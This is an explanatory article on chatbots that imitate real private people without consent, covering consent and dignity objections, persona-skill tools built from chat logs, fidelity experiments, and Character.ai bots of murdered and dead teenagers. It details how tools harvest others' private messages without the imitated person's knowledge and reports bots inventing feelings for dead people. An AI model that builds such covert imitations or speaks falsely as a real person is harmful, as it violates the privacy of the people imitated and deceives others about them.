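# Chatbots that imitate real private people without their consent

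## What does it mean to make a chatbot of a private person?

An imitation bot is a chatbot set up to speak as a particular real person. It answers under that person's name and in roughly their style, and it may also draw on their history and opinions. Many of these bots portray celebrities, but the same tools can imitate anyone who has left enough text behind. People have used them to imitate former partners, colleagues and, as Loh reported in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot*, a teenage murder victim, without her father's knowledge. Often nobody has asked the person or their family for permission.

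Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her after four years. She uploads their messages to a chatbot service and asks it to reply the way he would. She talks to the chatbot most evenings for a couple of months. It uses his nicknames for her and dodges questions the way he did. She tells nobody, and he never hears of it.

The story is invented, but people do make chatbots like this. In *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, Zhang described young people in China who upload an ex's chat logs, social media posts and photos to an AI platform. There, a package named Ex-partner.skill turns the material into a first chatbot version of the ex, which users then refine with memories of trips, eating habits, anniversaries and old arguments.

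The boyfriend in the story is the imitated person, the real person, living or dead, whom the bot represents. The woman is the maker, the user who sets the bot up. She is also the only one who talks to it, but a maker can also publish a bot for strangers to chat with and never open it again. Researchers divide the roles more finely. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Mimetic Models*, separated the target whom a model simulates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it and the interactor who deals with it. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Automatons*, combined the creator and operator and added a spectator, who watches without taking part. In both schemes, the target is the only one who need not do anything or know that the bot exists.

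The boyfriend is also a private individual, someone who, unlike a politician or a film star, has not sought a public role. Many people fall in between. Brigham, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who studies companion apps, found companions that used the name and photos of an influencer. A crime can make a schoolgirl's name known across a country, though she never sought publicity. The distinction matters partly because strangers can compare a bot of a film star with what they already know about the star, whereas a bot of a private individual may be their first source of information about that person.

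### What varies from one bot to another

A judgement about the woman's bot may not apply to other bots. Five facts about a bot seem to matter most in judging it.

Cases differ in whether the imitated person is alive. A living person can find the bot, object to it, or lose a friend or a job over it. If the person is dead, relatives can still come across the bot, and somebody has to decide who may speak for the dead person. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) ask in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* whether next of kin should be able to consent, and what follows if they then use the copy to promote a cause the dead person opposed.

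The maker may work from public facts, private messages or invention, and most bots probably mix them. Private messages raise a problem because the other person wrote them for one reader. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity, a breach of privacy occurs when information leaves the setting whose norms governed its sharing. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to message archives and concludes that a message sent in a private channel does not carry consent to flow elsewhere. If the woman had no messages and invented the man's feelings, instructing the bot to be sorry and to want her back, nothing private would leak, but the bot would attribute to the man words he may never have thought of saying.

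A bot can be open only to its maker, to anyone with a link, or to the public. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) identified 489 companion apps and worked through 30 of them step by step; 16 let users share the companions they had made with the public and 13 did not. "Private" usually means private from other users, so a woman who tells nobody about her bot has probably still shared her conversations with a company. Of the 27 apps in the sample for which the researchers found a privacy policy, 19 had one stating that the company collects users' conversations with their companions.

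People also make these bots for different purposes, such as comfort, romance, sex, or having a target for abuse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues add rehearsal, as when someone practises a job interview or a date with a model of the person they are about to meet. A maker can use the same bot for comfort at first and later for sexual talk or insults without changing it, so its set-up may not show how it is being used.

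Finally, the imitated person may have refused, may never have faced the question, or may have been impossible to ask. If the boyfriend had once said that he would hate to be imitated, the woman would be knowingly acting against his wishes. Since he never said so, she can tell herself that he might not mind, though makers who do not ask may sometimes have a fair idea of what the answer would be. People who died before chatbots of this kind existed could hardly have formed a view on them, let alone left instructions.

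### What an imitation bot is not

Public debate about synthetic likenesses has centred on deepfakes, which are images or recordings that show a real person doing something they never did. Sexual deepfakes are easy to make. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) describes phone apps that can turn a clothed picture of someone into an explicit one. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, a model of a person differs from a deepfake because it is interactive. A deepfake typically shows fixed behaviour that somebody planned in advance, while a model of a person responds to new situations with new behaviour. Nobody, including the maker, has therefore written or read most of what an imitation bot will say. Apps often combine imitation bots with deepfakes. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that, of the 30 apps Brigham and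 colleagues examined, 14 accept an image of a real person as the basis for a companion's looks and nine can generate explicit images.

Fictional characters fall outside the definition because they don't represent a real person. A reporter for 404 Media tried a chatbot with stock personas, such as a man who stopped texting after a date. A user could easily turn that persona into an imitation bot by giving it the name, job and excuses of a real man who stopped texting them. It would be an imitation even if the likeness were poor, because what matters is whom the maker intends it to represent. For the same reason, a character who happens to talk like a stranger is not a bot of that stranger.

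Bots of celebrities do represent real people. Loh mentions bots of Elon Musk, Nicki Minaj and Ryan Gosling that users made on Character.ai, a platform where people build and publish chatbots. They differ from the woman's bot because they usually draw on mostly public material and because their subjects chose a life in which strangers talk about them. How much that choice permits others to do is a separate dispute.

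Someone who commits fraud by impersonation wants a third party to believe that the real person is writing. A chatbot may well be able to create that belief. Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitator of a member of their team from ten years of his messages and had it chat with 20 of his friends and colleagues. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 reported no suspicion. The woman's case involves no third party, and she knows that she is talking to a chatbot.

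That experiment also belongs to the last neighbouring group, clones made with consent, because the man the system imitated had helped to build it. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025), an essay on AI copies of living people, reserves the term "unauthorized cloning" for copies made without the person's explicit permission. The distinction is worth keeping, although consent does not resolve every problem. The Conversation's *An influencer's AI clone started offering fans mind-blowing sexual experiences* concerns CarynAI, a chatbot of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, who ended one version in early 2024 because she felt that she no longer controlled it. A person can also consent only for themselves, and the archive behind the system that Wellyanto and colleagues built contained messages involving 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly consented to its use.

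Labeling a chatbot as an AI tells users what they are talking to, but it doesn't change whom the bot represents, much as the word "drawing" under a portrait does not stop it from being a portrait of the sitter. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Loh that the bot of the murdered teenager was "not quite impersonation", because it seemed transparent that it was an AI model, but added that it was not a parody either. Brigham and colleagues saw AI disclaimers in 14 of their 30 apps, and in nine of those the notice sat at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it out of view. Even with a perfect label, users could still draw conclusions about the person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expect that they will, and more so when the model is more accurate, because people dismiss the oddities of a crude copy as glitches but take those of a good one as signs of the person's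 character.

### Three kinds of objection

If the woman's bot deceives nobody, an objection to it has to rest on something other than deception. There are three main candidates.

On the harm-based criterion, a bot is objectionable only if it harms someone or risks doing so, whether that is the imitated person, the user, a relative or a new partner. ISPR's *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* (2026), a repost of Zhang's article, quotes a marriage consultant who applied a similar rule to infidelity, though hers does not consider harm to the ex. She said a digital ex is not cheating as long as it does not harm the current partner.

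Under the consent-based criterion, a bot is objectionable if the imitated person has not agreed to it. Nobody has to show that anyone suffered, and good results do not make up for the missing agreement. A lawyer in the same article made a similar point, warning that using an ex's chat records without consent could violate personal information laws. The criterion is broader than that warning because it also applies to a bot whose maker used no records and invented everything.

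The dignitary objection is that a bot treats the person it imitates disrespectfully, as a thing for someone else's use, whether or not that person suffers. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine students who verbally abuse a model of their teaching assistant, and ask what harm the real assistant has suffered. Someone who holds the dignitary objection can answer "perhaps none" and still think the students wronged the assistant. The objection can also apply when the person has agreed to be imitated. Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the possibility that nobody can truly consent to a digital copy of themselves, just as nobody can truly consent to slavery.

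The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm combine these concerns in one test. As Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe it, a "digital duplicate" of a person is permissible if there is informed consent and openness towards third parties, the duplicate has some minimal positive value, appropriate steps are taken against harm, and the setting does not require the real person's presence. Meeting these conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible, but the wording does not imply that one made without consent is wrong. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider a person who duplicates an ex-partner to keep some form of connection, and leave open whether the ex's consent is necessary.

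### The undiscovered bot

The three objections overlap in most real cases, because a bot that upsets its subject usually also lacks their consent and may well demean them. To tell which objection matters, one has to consider a case without the upset. One such case is an undiscovered bot, which is an imitation bot that the imitated person never learns about and that has no traceable effect on their life.

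The woman's bot is nearly such a case, but it needs a few more assumptions. No friend sees her screen, and the company that stores the conversations never leaks them. She does not use the bot to work out how to win him back. She deletes it long before they meet at a wedding years later, where she treats him exactly as she would have if she had never used it. He dies at eighty-five without having heard of the bot, and her use of it never affected his life.

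Someone who holds only the harm-based criterion must then look for harm elsewhere. The bot might have hindered the woman's own recovery, she might have risked discovery at the time, or the man's life might have gone worse in some way he never noticed. If none of this is true, she did nothing objectionable by this criterion. Under the consent-based criterion, the bot was objectionable from the first evening, whatever happened afterwards. The dignitary objection depends on how she used the bot. Someone who raises it might accept a few weeks of saying goodbye but condemn a bot kept to humiliate him, even though he would have been equally unaware of both.

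## How are these bots made, and how closely do they resemble the person?

The woman in the example could have made her bot by filling in a character page on a companion platform, asking a general-purpose assistant to play her ex, or using a tool that distils his messages into a persona skill, a reusable package of files that makes an AI agent act like him. All three methods supply an existing language model with a text about him and her latest message, and the model generates a reply that fits both, so she doesn't need to train a model. The methods differ in where the text about him comes from.

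The maker fills in a character page with a name, a short biography and a greeting, uploads a photo, and sometimes adds a voice clip. The platform adds the text to the instructions that the model receives with every message from the user. The photo and voice change how the bot looks and sounds, but usually don't affect what it writes. If the biography is only a hundred words long, the model has to make up almost everything else about the person. If a user asks a bot imitating a man how his mother is, it will probably answer even if the page never mentions a mother, because language models tend to continue a role with something plausible. A week later, it may describe a different mother if the first answer is no longer in the part of the conversation that the model can read.

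The easiest method is to ask a general assistant to imitate the person, which can take a single sentence. The assistant can use what its model learned about the person in training, what the user adds, and what it finds by searching the web. That may work tolerably for a film star, but a search for a private individual might turn up a staff page, a race time and two other people with the same name, and the assistant may not be able to tell which person the user means.

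Kassis (2026), in *мімео*, tested something close to this with four well-known experts. An AI agent answered 20 questions about little-known positions the experts had taken. When told in a single line to be the expert, the agent named a wrong position in one to three answers, depending on which AI model graded them. When given a profile that a model had written from memory, it did so in three or four. It never did so without a persona, or with a profile compiled from the expert's published work. Kassis concedes that a gap of three answers in 20 could be chance, and relies on all four graders having found the same pattern. But the graders all marked the same answers, so their agreement does not make the sample any larger. It is still plausible that telling a model to be someone makes it more likely to guess what they think, and a model would have to guess far more about an ex-boyfriend than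 about a published scientist.

### From messages to a persona skill

For an AI agent, a skill is a folder of written instructions that it loads when a task calls for them. Programmers use skills to show agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, how to do a particular job. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system that creates a skill based on a particular person. Its main example is a colleague who leaves a company and takes years of know-how with them.

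The system first collects material about the person. The maker must supply an alias and can add a line about the person's job, a line about their personality, and source material such as chats, emails, documents and screenshots. *dot-skill*, a project by titanwings, describes how an agent collects a colleague's messages from Feishu, a Chinese workplace platform. From group chats, the agent takes only what the colleague wrote. From a private chat, it takes both sides, because a reply often makes no sense without the message before it. The agent opens the private chat with the maker's own login, so the colleague doesn't have to agree to anything. In one variant, the agent first sends the colleague a one-word greeting to locate the chat, which may be the only sign of the project they ever see.

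The agent then analyses the material and writes two files. The "work" file describes what the person knows and how they work, such as the checks an engineer runs on new code and the order in which they run them. The "persona" file describes how the person talks and deals with people. Zhou and colleagues keep the two apart because, in their view, many persona systems fail by confusing facts, judgement and tone of voice. A combined file joins them, but the maker can also load either one alone, so a team can use a departed engineer's checklist without imitating the way he talked.

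Zhou and colleagues define the finished package as S = (A, M, L), where A is the set of files, M the metadata and installation information, and L the record of versions and corrections. No term represents likeness to the person. They claim only to have built a file format and a way of producing and revising it, and they leave later studies to test whether a skill reproduces anyone faithfully or improves the work.

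When a maker objects that "he would not say that", the agent writes a correction recording the scene, the wrong reply and the right one, saves the old version and rebuilds the files. This improves the likeness only if the maker remembers the person accurately and wants an accurate copy. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can build in the editor's bias and make disputed matters look settled. In the woman's case, nobody else checks her corrections. If the bot tells her that he left because he was bored, and she objects that he would never say that, it will give a different reason from then on, whether or not boredom was the real one.

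The system has a separate preset for private relationships, which changes the prompts and the assumptions about consent but keeps the same package format. Zhou and colleagues list non-consensual simulation and the misuse of private chats among its risks, and they write that responsible deployment requires "explicit participation". But they leave consent to a separate review outside the system. The system itself offers local storage, editing and deletion, which are all controls for the maker. These controls may keep the woman's files away from strangers, but her ex cannot use them because he does not have the files.

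The project's later introductory page, *colleague-skill*, lists exes, partners, parents and friends as subjects for the relationship preset. Its demonstration is a bot of the maker's crush, built from six months of chat logs and a short description. When the user asks whether it thought about them today, the bot says it did, a little. Chat logs that may capture how someone writes are hardly evidence of whom that person was thinking about that day.

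### The ex-partner tools

By April 2026, several programmers had published tools for imitating former partners. One of them, therealXiaomanChu, advertises a skill that talks to you the way your ex did, and about 5,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred it. *Distilling Persons into Agents* (2026), a survey of six such projects, found nearly the same layout in the tools for copying colleagues, exes and oneself. It suggests that the projects may have arrived at this layout independently because it is the least one needs to describe a person. But at least *Ex-Partner.skill* seems to have taken its layout from the colleague tool, which its developer credits as the direct inspiration.

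The main change in *Ex-Partner.skill* was to replace the work file with a file of relationship memories: shared experiences, date spots, inside jokes, fights and a timeline. Its persona file has five layers: hard rules, identity, speech style, emotional patterns and behaviour in the relationship. The developer recommends exports from the messaging app WeChat as the richest source. The tool also accepts logs from QQ (another Chinese messenger), screenshots of social media, the maker's own description of the ex-partner, and photos, from which it reads the time and place stored by the phone. *create-ex*, a similar tool, adds iMessage, text messages and exports from platforms such as Weibo and Instagram.

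When the user writes to a bot made with *create-ex*, the model first uses the persona file to decide whether the ex would answer, and in what mood. It then looks for relevant memories and writes the reply in the ex's style. The rules in the first persona layer override everything else.

Both tools require only a nickname, so a maker can skip the source material and describe the person with labels instead. The resulting skill is little more than a character page with extra files. In *Ex-Partner.skill* the maker can choose labels such as "avoidant", "jealous" or "leaves on read", and *create-ex* turns labels like these into rules of behaviour. A woman who thinks of her ex as jealous may therefore get a jealous bot even if nothing in his messages suggests jealousy. Similarly, in one of the demonstrations in *colleague-skill*, the maker describes an engineer as a blame-shifter. When the user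 asks whether it caused a bug, the bot points to other people's changes.

*create-ex* first asks for a nickname, an outline of the relationship, and the ex's personality, but not whether the ex agreed to be imitated. *Ex-Partner.skill* includes a notice that it is for reflection and emotional healing, not harassment or stalking, but relies on makers to comply. Its delete command is also called "let-go".

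### What ten messages contain

This invented exchange shows how much a short chat log contains. Late one evening, a woman asks her boyfriend whether he is coming on Saturday. He replies "depends", in lower case with no full stop. She asks on what, and he explains that his sister has stopped taking her medication again, so he may have to drive to his mother's. She says she is sorry, and that she took the same pills when she was nineteen. He sends a laughing emoji and says that at least his family is never boring. She tells him that he always jokes when he is worried. He ignores this and asks if she has eaten. She says she had noodles with Daniel, who has lost his job and has not told his wife. He ends with "ok bean. sleep".

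The tools that imitate ex-partners scan for speech habits, emotional patterns, and shared routines and events. A model given these ten messages would probably extract something like the following.

| Extracted item | File | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies in lower case, laughing emoji, "bean" as a pet name | Persona | Him |
| Always jokes when worried, then changes the subject to food or sleep | Persona | Him, partly on her word |
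| Saturday was in doubt because of his family | Memories | The couple and his family |
| His sister has stopped taking her medication before | Memories | His sister |
| She took the same medication at nineteen | Memories | Her |
| Daniel has lost his job and is hiding it from his wife | Memories | Daniel and his wife |

He made only one joke in this log, and the word "always" came from her. A model that summarises the chat may still store her claim as a trait he has shown. *TA skill*, another tool of this type, attaches a confidence level and a source to every inferred trait, so the bot's maker could at least see that the evidence for this one is mostly her own opinion.

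Four people outside the couple are mentioned in the ten messages, but they wrote none of them. Daniel's secret doesn't improve the likeness, but nothing obvious would stop a tool that reads the whole conversation from including it. If she ever shares the skill, she may share the secret too. In a large archive, other people may have written most of the text. The man whom Wellyanto and colleagues imitated had sent only 38.9 per cent of the 434,085 messages in his archive.

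### Can friends tell the copy from the person?

*Distilling Persons into Agents* points out that the tools for imitating colleagues and exes come without any test of fidelity. Wellyanto and colleagues did test a copy, using what they call the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator who knows the target chats for up to ten minutes with two players, labelled only X and Y. One is the target, and the other pretends to be the target. They discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then decides which player is real. The rules forbid personal questions that would give the answer away, such as what the interrogator gave the target for a birthday.

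The researchers first had people play without any AI. Ten groups of three friends, mostly students, played 30 rounds, and the interrogators picked the right person in 17, which is statistically no better than guessing.

They then introduced their imitator of the lead author. For each reply, the system searched his messages for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat. It gave these to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with his scores on a personality test, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. As with a persona skill, the model only reads about the person and undergoes no further training. But here the target cooperated. A man's ex-girlfriend may well have his messages, but she is unlikely to have an autobiography that he wrote for the purpose.

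The 20 friends and colleagues who played against the system were all men who had known the author for two to 13 years, and nobody had told them that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the system took the author's place while a human friend tried to imitate him, and the interrogator judged the system to be the real author in seven of them. In 20 rounds, the author played against the system, and the interrogators correctly chose him in 13.

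Neither result differs reliably from chance. A score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent, so the friends may have been guessing or may have been able to spot the real man four times out of five. The comparison was also uneven, because the author had to answer two chats at once while a separate copy of the system handled each. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and a newer one might do better. But the set topics steered the chats away from shared memories, which are what someone would want to discuss with a bot of their ex.

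In the study's all-human rounds, friends who knew each other well mistook one person for another 13 times out of 30. The impostors had their own memories, values and tempers, but these often did not give them away in a ten-minute conversation about an elephant. Passing such a test therefore cannot show that a bot shares the target's character.

### Resemblance in style and in character

The system that Wellyanto and colleagues built exaggerated the author's style. Friends noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times, and a catchphrase at the start of a conversation that he tends to save for the end. Other friends found the system too passive. One had called the player incompetent and thought the real man would have pushed back, and another expected him to be more proactive. The researchers point out that their prompt, which told the system to stay on topic, may have discouraged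 it from arguing.

Other research suggests that a bot can match a person's style more closely than their opinions, or the reverse. Wellyanto and colleagues cite the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how plausibly they came from a volunteer. Further training on the volunteer's messages captured everyday style better, while looking up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. The imitations fooled strangers far more easily than acquaintances, so someone who knows a private individual only through a bot would find it hard to notice its mistakes. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite Peng and colleagues, who built "digital twins" from more than 500 answers that each participant had given about themselves. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with those of the real people at only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

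Kassis tried to measure voice and judgement separately. On short questions, AI judges could identify which of the four experts an answer was meant to imitate far more often than chance, even when the persona was a single line. A profile compiled from the expert's own work was no more recognisable than one that a model had written from memory, so a voice can be recognisable because it matches a stereotype. The experiment could not show whether the profiles made the agent decide as the expert would, because the agent scored between 94 and 100 per cent on the decision tests without any persona.

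Style should be easier to copy because every message the boyfriend sent is an example of how he writes, and a model has four years of them. Those messages may contain only two examples, or none, of him deciding whether to lie to spare someone's feelings or admit that he was wrong to leave. Where the log has no example, the model has to rely on what people generally write in such situations, but it will still use his spelling.

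Writing style is some evidence of character. A man who dodges questions in his messages probably dodges them in person, and a bot made from those messages might predict quite well how he would dodge one. But the messages show only how he writes to one person. When Wellyanto and colleagues gave an early version of their system only the author's WhatsApp messages, which were to his family, the bot was polite and reserved. A version that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. He had written both sets, but a stranger could not have learned much from either bot about how he behaves with the other group. The woman's bot is at best a likeness of her boyfriend as he was with her during the years the log covers.

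A bot that imitates a man poorly can still harm his privacy, because its memories file can be accurate even where its persona is wrong. The bot might accurately describe his sister's medication and, in the next message, express remorse he never felt.

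## What has happened with bots of murdered and other dead people?

Between October 2024 and March 2025, relatives and journalists found bots on Character.ai that imitated dead children and teenagers. As far as anyone has reported, people outside the families made them. Unlike the man in the earlier example, the people imitated could not have found the bots themselves, but some of their parents did.

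### Jennifer Ann Crecente

In February 2006, an 18-year-old in Austin, Texas, lured his ex-girlfriend Jennifer Ann Crecente into the woods and shot her. She was also 18, and in her last year of high school. Forbes reports that her father, Drew Crecente, last spoke to her on 14 February and that she was murdered the next day, while the Latin Times dates the murder to the 14th. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that her divorced parents founded separate organisations in her name to prevent teen dating violence. Her father also set up a Google alert for her name, which occasionally turned up a spam site or a news report about the case.

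On 2 October 2024, the alert led him to a Character.ai profile with Jennifer's full name and yearbook photo. Loh reported that Google had indexed the page and sent the alert that morning. The profile described her as if she were alive, as a video game journalist who kept up with entertainment news. The Daily Dot (2024) quotes a listing that called her "a knowledgeable and friendly AI character" who could advise users on writing and editing.

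None of this resembled her. Her father suspected that an AI-generated biography had confused her with her uncle, Brian Crecente, a former reporter who founded the gaming news site Kotaku. That is plausible if the maker supplied little more than her rare surname. The maker may have known little else about her, but the photo matched those in press reports of her death, so the maker had probably seen at least one of those reports.

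A counter on the profile showed 69 chats. Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman* reported this as nearly 70 people, although one person can start many chats. It is unclear what the bot said in them. Drew Crecente did not talk to it, and the page was already down when the Daily Dot tried to.

He contacted the company at once, by email according to The Washington Post and through the customer support form according to Loh. He asked it to delete the bot and keep all data on whoever had uploaded it. In a letter that his brother passed to the Daily Dot, he also demanded that the company block further attempts to re-create his daughter. He called commercial use of the character "patently offensive" and accused the company of inflicting emotional distress on her family. He received an automated reply with a case number.

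Meanwhile, Brian Crecente complained on X to his almost 31,000 followers. Character.ai replied there an hour and a half later, thanking him and saying that it was deleting the bot because it broke the company's rules against impersonation. Drew Crecente told Loh that he had heard nothing more himself, and that he worried about families without a journalist among them. The support form might also have worked in another day or two, but the public complaint worked faster.

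Futurism's later article, *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024), dates the affair to August and says the company apologised. The month must be wrong, since Brian Crecente's post is dated 2 October. The apology is also doubtful, because the company's reply on X did not contain one and Drew Crecente complained to Loh that he should have received one.

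### Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey

Later the same month, The Telegraph found bots of two British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, on the platform. Russell took her own life in 2017, aged 14, after viewing posts about suicide and depression. Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023. According to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*, the company said it had deleted the user-made bots after being alerted to them.

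*A gut punch* (Carroll, 2024) adds that one bot used Molly's photo and a slight misspelling of her name, and told users it was an "expert on the final years of Molly's life". Someone speaking as Molly would hardly describe herself that way, so this bot may have been closer to a macabre guide than to an imitation of her. The misspelling could have been accidental, but it would also get a bot past a filter that looks for the exact name. Carroll also mentions a bot of Brianna's mother, who is alive, but gives no details.

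On 8 November, Ofcom (2024), the British communications regulator, cited both girls in an open letter to online services about how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. Ofcom described the bots as "virtual clones" of real people and dead children.

### Victims of school shootings

In December 2024, Futurism reported on Character.ai bots of school shooters and of the children they had killed at Columbine High School, Sandy Hook and Robb elementary schools, and a school in Belgrade. The youngest child was six, and that child's bot listed nearly 16,000 chats. Many profiles gave a child's full name, photo and biographical details. Some presented the child as a ghost or an angel who would tell users where and at what age the child had died, and others cast the user as the child's friend, teacher, parent or love interest. Futurism also reported on simulations of whole shootings with vague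 titles such as "Texas School", which named real victims only after the user had joined the chat.

Futurism withheld the victims' names, and its article includes no comment from their families. Some of the parents may never have heard of the bots. Even a parent with an alert like Drew Crecente's would probably not have learned of a simulation called "Texas School".

The company did not answer Futurism's questions, but it deactivated the shooter bots that the reporters had listed. More than a month later, Futurism found that the platform still hosted numerous bots of perpetrators and victims. Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025), however, says that the company had removed the bots. Both could be true if the company removed only the ones it knew about, or if users made new ones. In early 2026, Futurism did a quick keyword search and found bots of at least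 ten killers, though it did not report any new bots of victims.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a Character.ai user, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after long and intimate conversations with a bot of Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, reported that Garcia discovered a bot of her son on Character.ai on 19 March 2025, and that her lawyers then found several more with a simple search. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) gives an earlier date for the discovery, "several months" after his death, but Nolan was writing the day after it happened.

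In *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User*, Harrison Dupré counted at least four bots of Setzer, each made by a different user. Some mocked him. According to Nolan, the bots' automated messages included "help me" and "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". One bot's maker called it a "tribute", but its profile presented Setzer's death as a game in which the user could try to free him from the platform.

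Garcia's lawyers said that one of the bots offered calls in Setzer's voice. One of them, Meetali Jain, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that she had tried a bot and found the voice "eerily similar". Jain took the case after Setzer died, so she presumably knew his voice only from recordings. When she asked the bot how he felt about his family missing him, it replied that it missed them too, but could help more people "in this consciousness". Setzer's messages to the Daenerys bot about coming home to her were part of the evidence in his mother's lawsuit against the company whose platform hosted the bot imitating him.

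The company deleted the bots soon after Harrison Dupré sent it the links, and said it was adding to its list of blocked characters. It had been less thorough with the bots of shooting victims. Harrison Dupré writes that only some of those disappeared after Futurism reported them. By July 2026 the company had settled the lawsuits that Garcia and other families brought over alleged injuries to minors. Garcia filed hers five months before she found the bots, so her original complaint could not have been about them.

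### What the families objected to

Errors about the dead person were not prominent among the reasons that families and their representatives gave for their anger. Drew Crecente said that the false details in Jennifer's profile were beside the point. A more accurate bot might well have upset him more, as the familiar voice seems to have upset Jain. Falsehood may matter more when a bot invents feelings, as the Setzer bot did, than when it gets somebody's hobbies wrong.

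Money came up more often. Drew Crecente told Forbes that no grieving father should find his dead daughter being used "to try and make money". Garcia accused Character.ai of caring only about "farming" young users' data. The company can hardly have earned much from 69 chats, so the amount was probably not the issue. Drew Crecente did not ask for a share. He wanted the bot removed and kept from returning, and he would presumably have wanted the same if a charity had hosted it for free. The commercial setting may have made the offence worse without being the only cause of it.

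Brian Crecente complained on X that the company was using his niece "without her dad's permission". Garcia's lawyers spoke more generally of technology that weakens people's control over their identities. Other objections were at least partly about living teenagers who use such platforms, rather than the person imitated. Brianna Ghey's mother, Esther, said that the bots showed how manipulative and dangerous the online world could be for young people, and Garcia asked how parents could trust the company with their children if it could not keep out bots of her son.

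Nearly everyone mentioned distress. Garcia said the bots traumatised her "all over again", in the month her son would have turned 16. The chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity Molly Russell's family and friends set up, predicted further heartache for everyone who had loved her. Brian Crecente wrote that it felt as if Jennifer had "been stolen from us again", and asked why grieving people had to report such bots and hope for the best.

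Drew Crecente would not have felt this distress if the 4:30 a.m. alert had failed, but he may have been objecting to more than the distress. People who are upset by something usually think it was wrong before they heard of it. Brian Crecente titled his blog post "AI and the death of Dignity", and Garcia said that the platform had let people desecrate her son's likeness. Both remarks fit the dignitary objection better than the harm-based criterion. But people made them in shock, so they are better evidence of how such a discovery feels than of which theory is right.

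### When the maker is bereaved

Bereaved people also make bots of the dead. Loh notes that many have turned to AI versions of someone they lost, hoping it would help them grieve. The persona-skill tools make these bots fairly easy to create.

A widower who builds a bot from his wife's messages chooses when to talk to it, whereas Drew Crecente came across a bot with his daughter's face without warning. Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at a cancer institute in Boston, told Loh that an unexpected likeness of a dead relative can be very upsetting even after many years. The widower would also know his wife well enough to notice many of the bot's mistakes, but a stranger chatting with a bot of a murdered child would not know the child well enough to do so.

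In other respects, his bot is more intrusive than the Crecente one. The Crecente profile seems to have contained nothing private, only a photo from the press and an invented career. The widower's bot contains what his wife told him about her health, her sister and perhaps her doubts about the marriage. She wrote those messages to him, and so far he has shared what they contain only with the company that runs the model. If he gave their children access to the bot, he would be sharing it with them too.

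A bot made out of grief and affection can still hurt other people. If a widower made a bot of his wife, her mother might find it on his laptop and react much as Garcia did. If he published it as a memorial, strangers could ask it anything, including whether she had really loved him.

### Who could have given permission?

Drew Crecente had not given permission for the bot of his daughter, but it is less clear whether he could have. It may be that only the person imitated can consent, before dying, that the family can consent afterwards, or that nobody can.

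Requiring advance consent respects the person's choice and keeps relatives from deciding in their own interest. But few people have left such instructions, and Jennifer Crecente, who died in 2006, had no chance to. Setzer could have, since he used the platform, but he was 14, and adults should hesitate to treat a 14-year-old's agreement as permanently binding. A strict requirement would therefore exclude bots of almost all the dead, including the widower's. Even a clear instruction does not cover every use, since a woman who agrees to a bot for her husband has not agreed to one that speaks to the public in her voice.

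Families can at least be asked. Brian Crecente seemed to assume that the decision belonged to the closest relative when he wrote, "I love Jen, but I'm not her father." But there may be more than one closest relative. Jennifer's parents were divorced, and in such a family one parent might want a bot that the other cannot bear. Another worry, raised by Kozlovski and Makhortykh, is that relatives could have a copy speak for a cause the dead person opposed. A campaigning charity might be tempted to do this with good intentions.

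One could give close relatives a veto over public bots of dead people without also letting them license such bots. A father can have good grounds to stop a stranger's bot of his dead daughter because he has to live with it, but those grounds don't make him her representative. Permitting a bot means deciding on her behalf how she will appear to others, and his own feelings are not enough to justify that.

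The remaining view, that nobody can consent for the dead, can lead to opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks consent is always necessary would conclude that every bot of a dead person who left no instructions is wrong. Someone who doubts that the dead still have interests to protect would conclude that no consent is needed and only the effects on the living matter. The first conclusion means the widower is wrong to do what he does alone in his kitchen, which seems too harsh. The second makes the Crecente bot acceptable as long as no relative or friend ever sees it, and many people would find that too lenient.

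The known cases do not show which of these answers is right. Nobody has reported that any of the dead teenagers had agreed to a bot, and the relatives who spoke out were appalled, so the bots lacked both advance consent and the family's consent. The answers lead to different conclusions mainly when a relative makes the bot or when the relatives never find out about it.

### How the bots came to light

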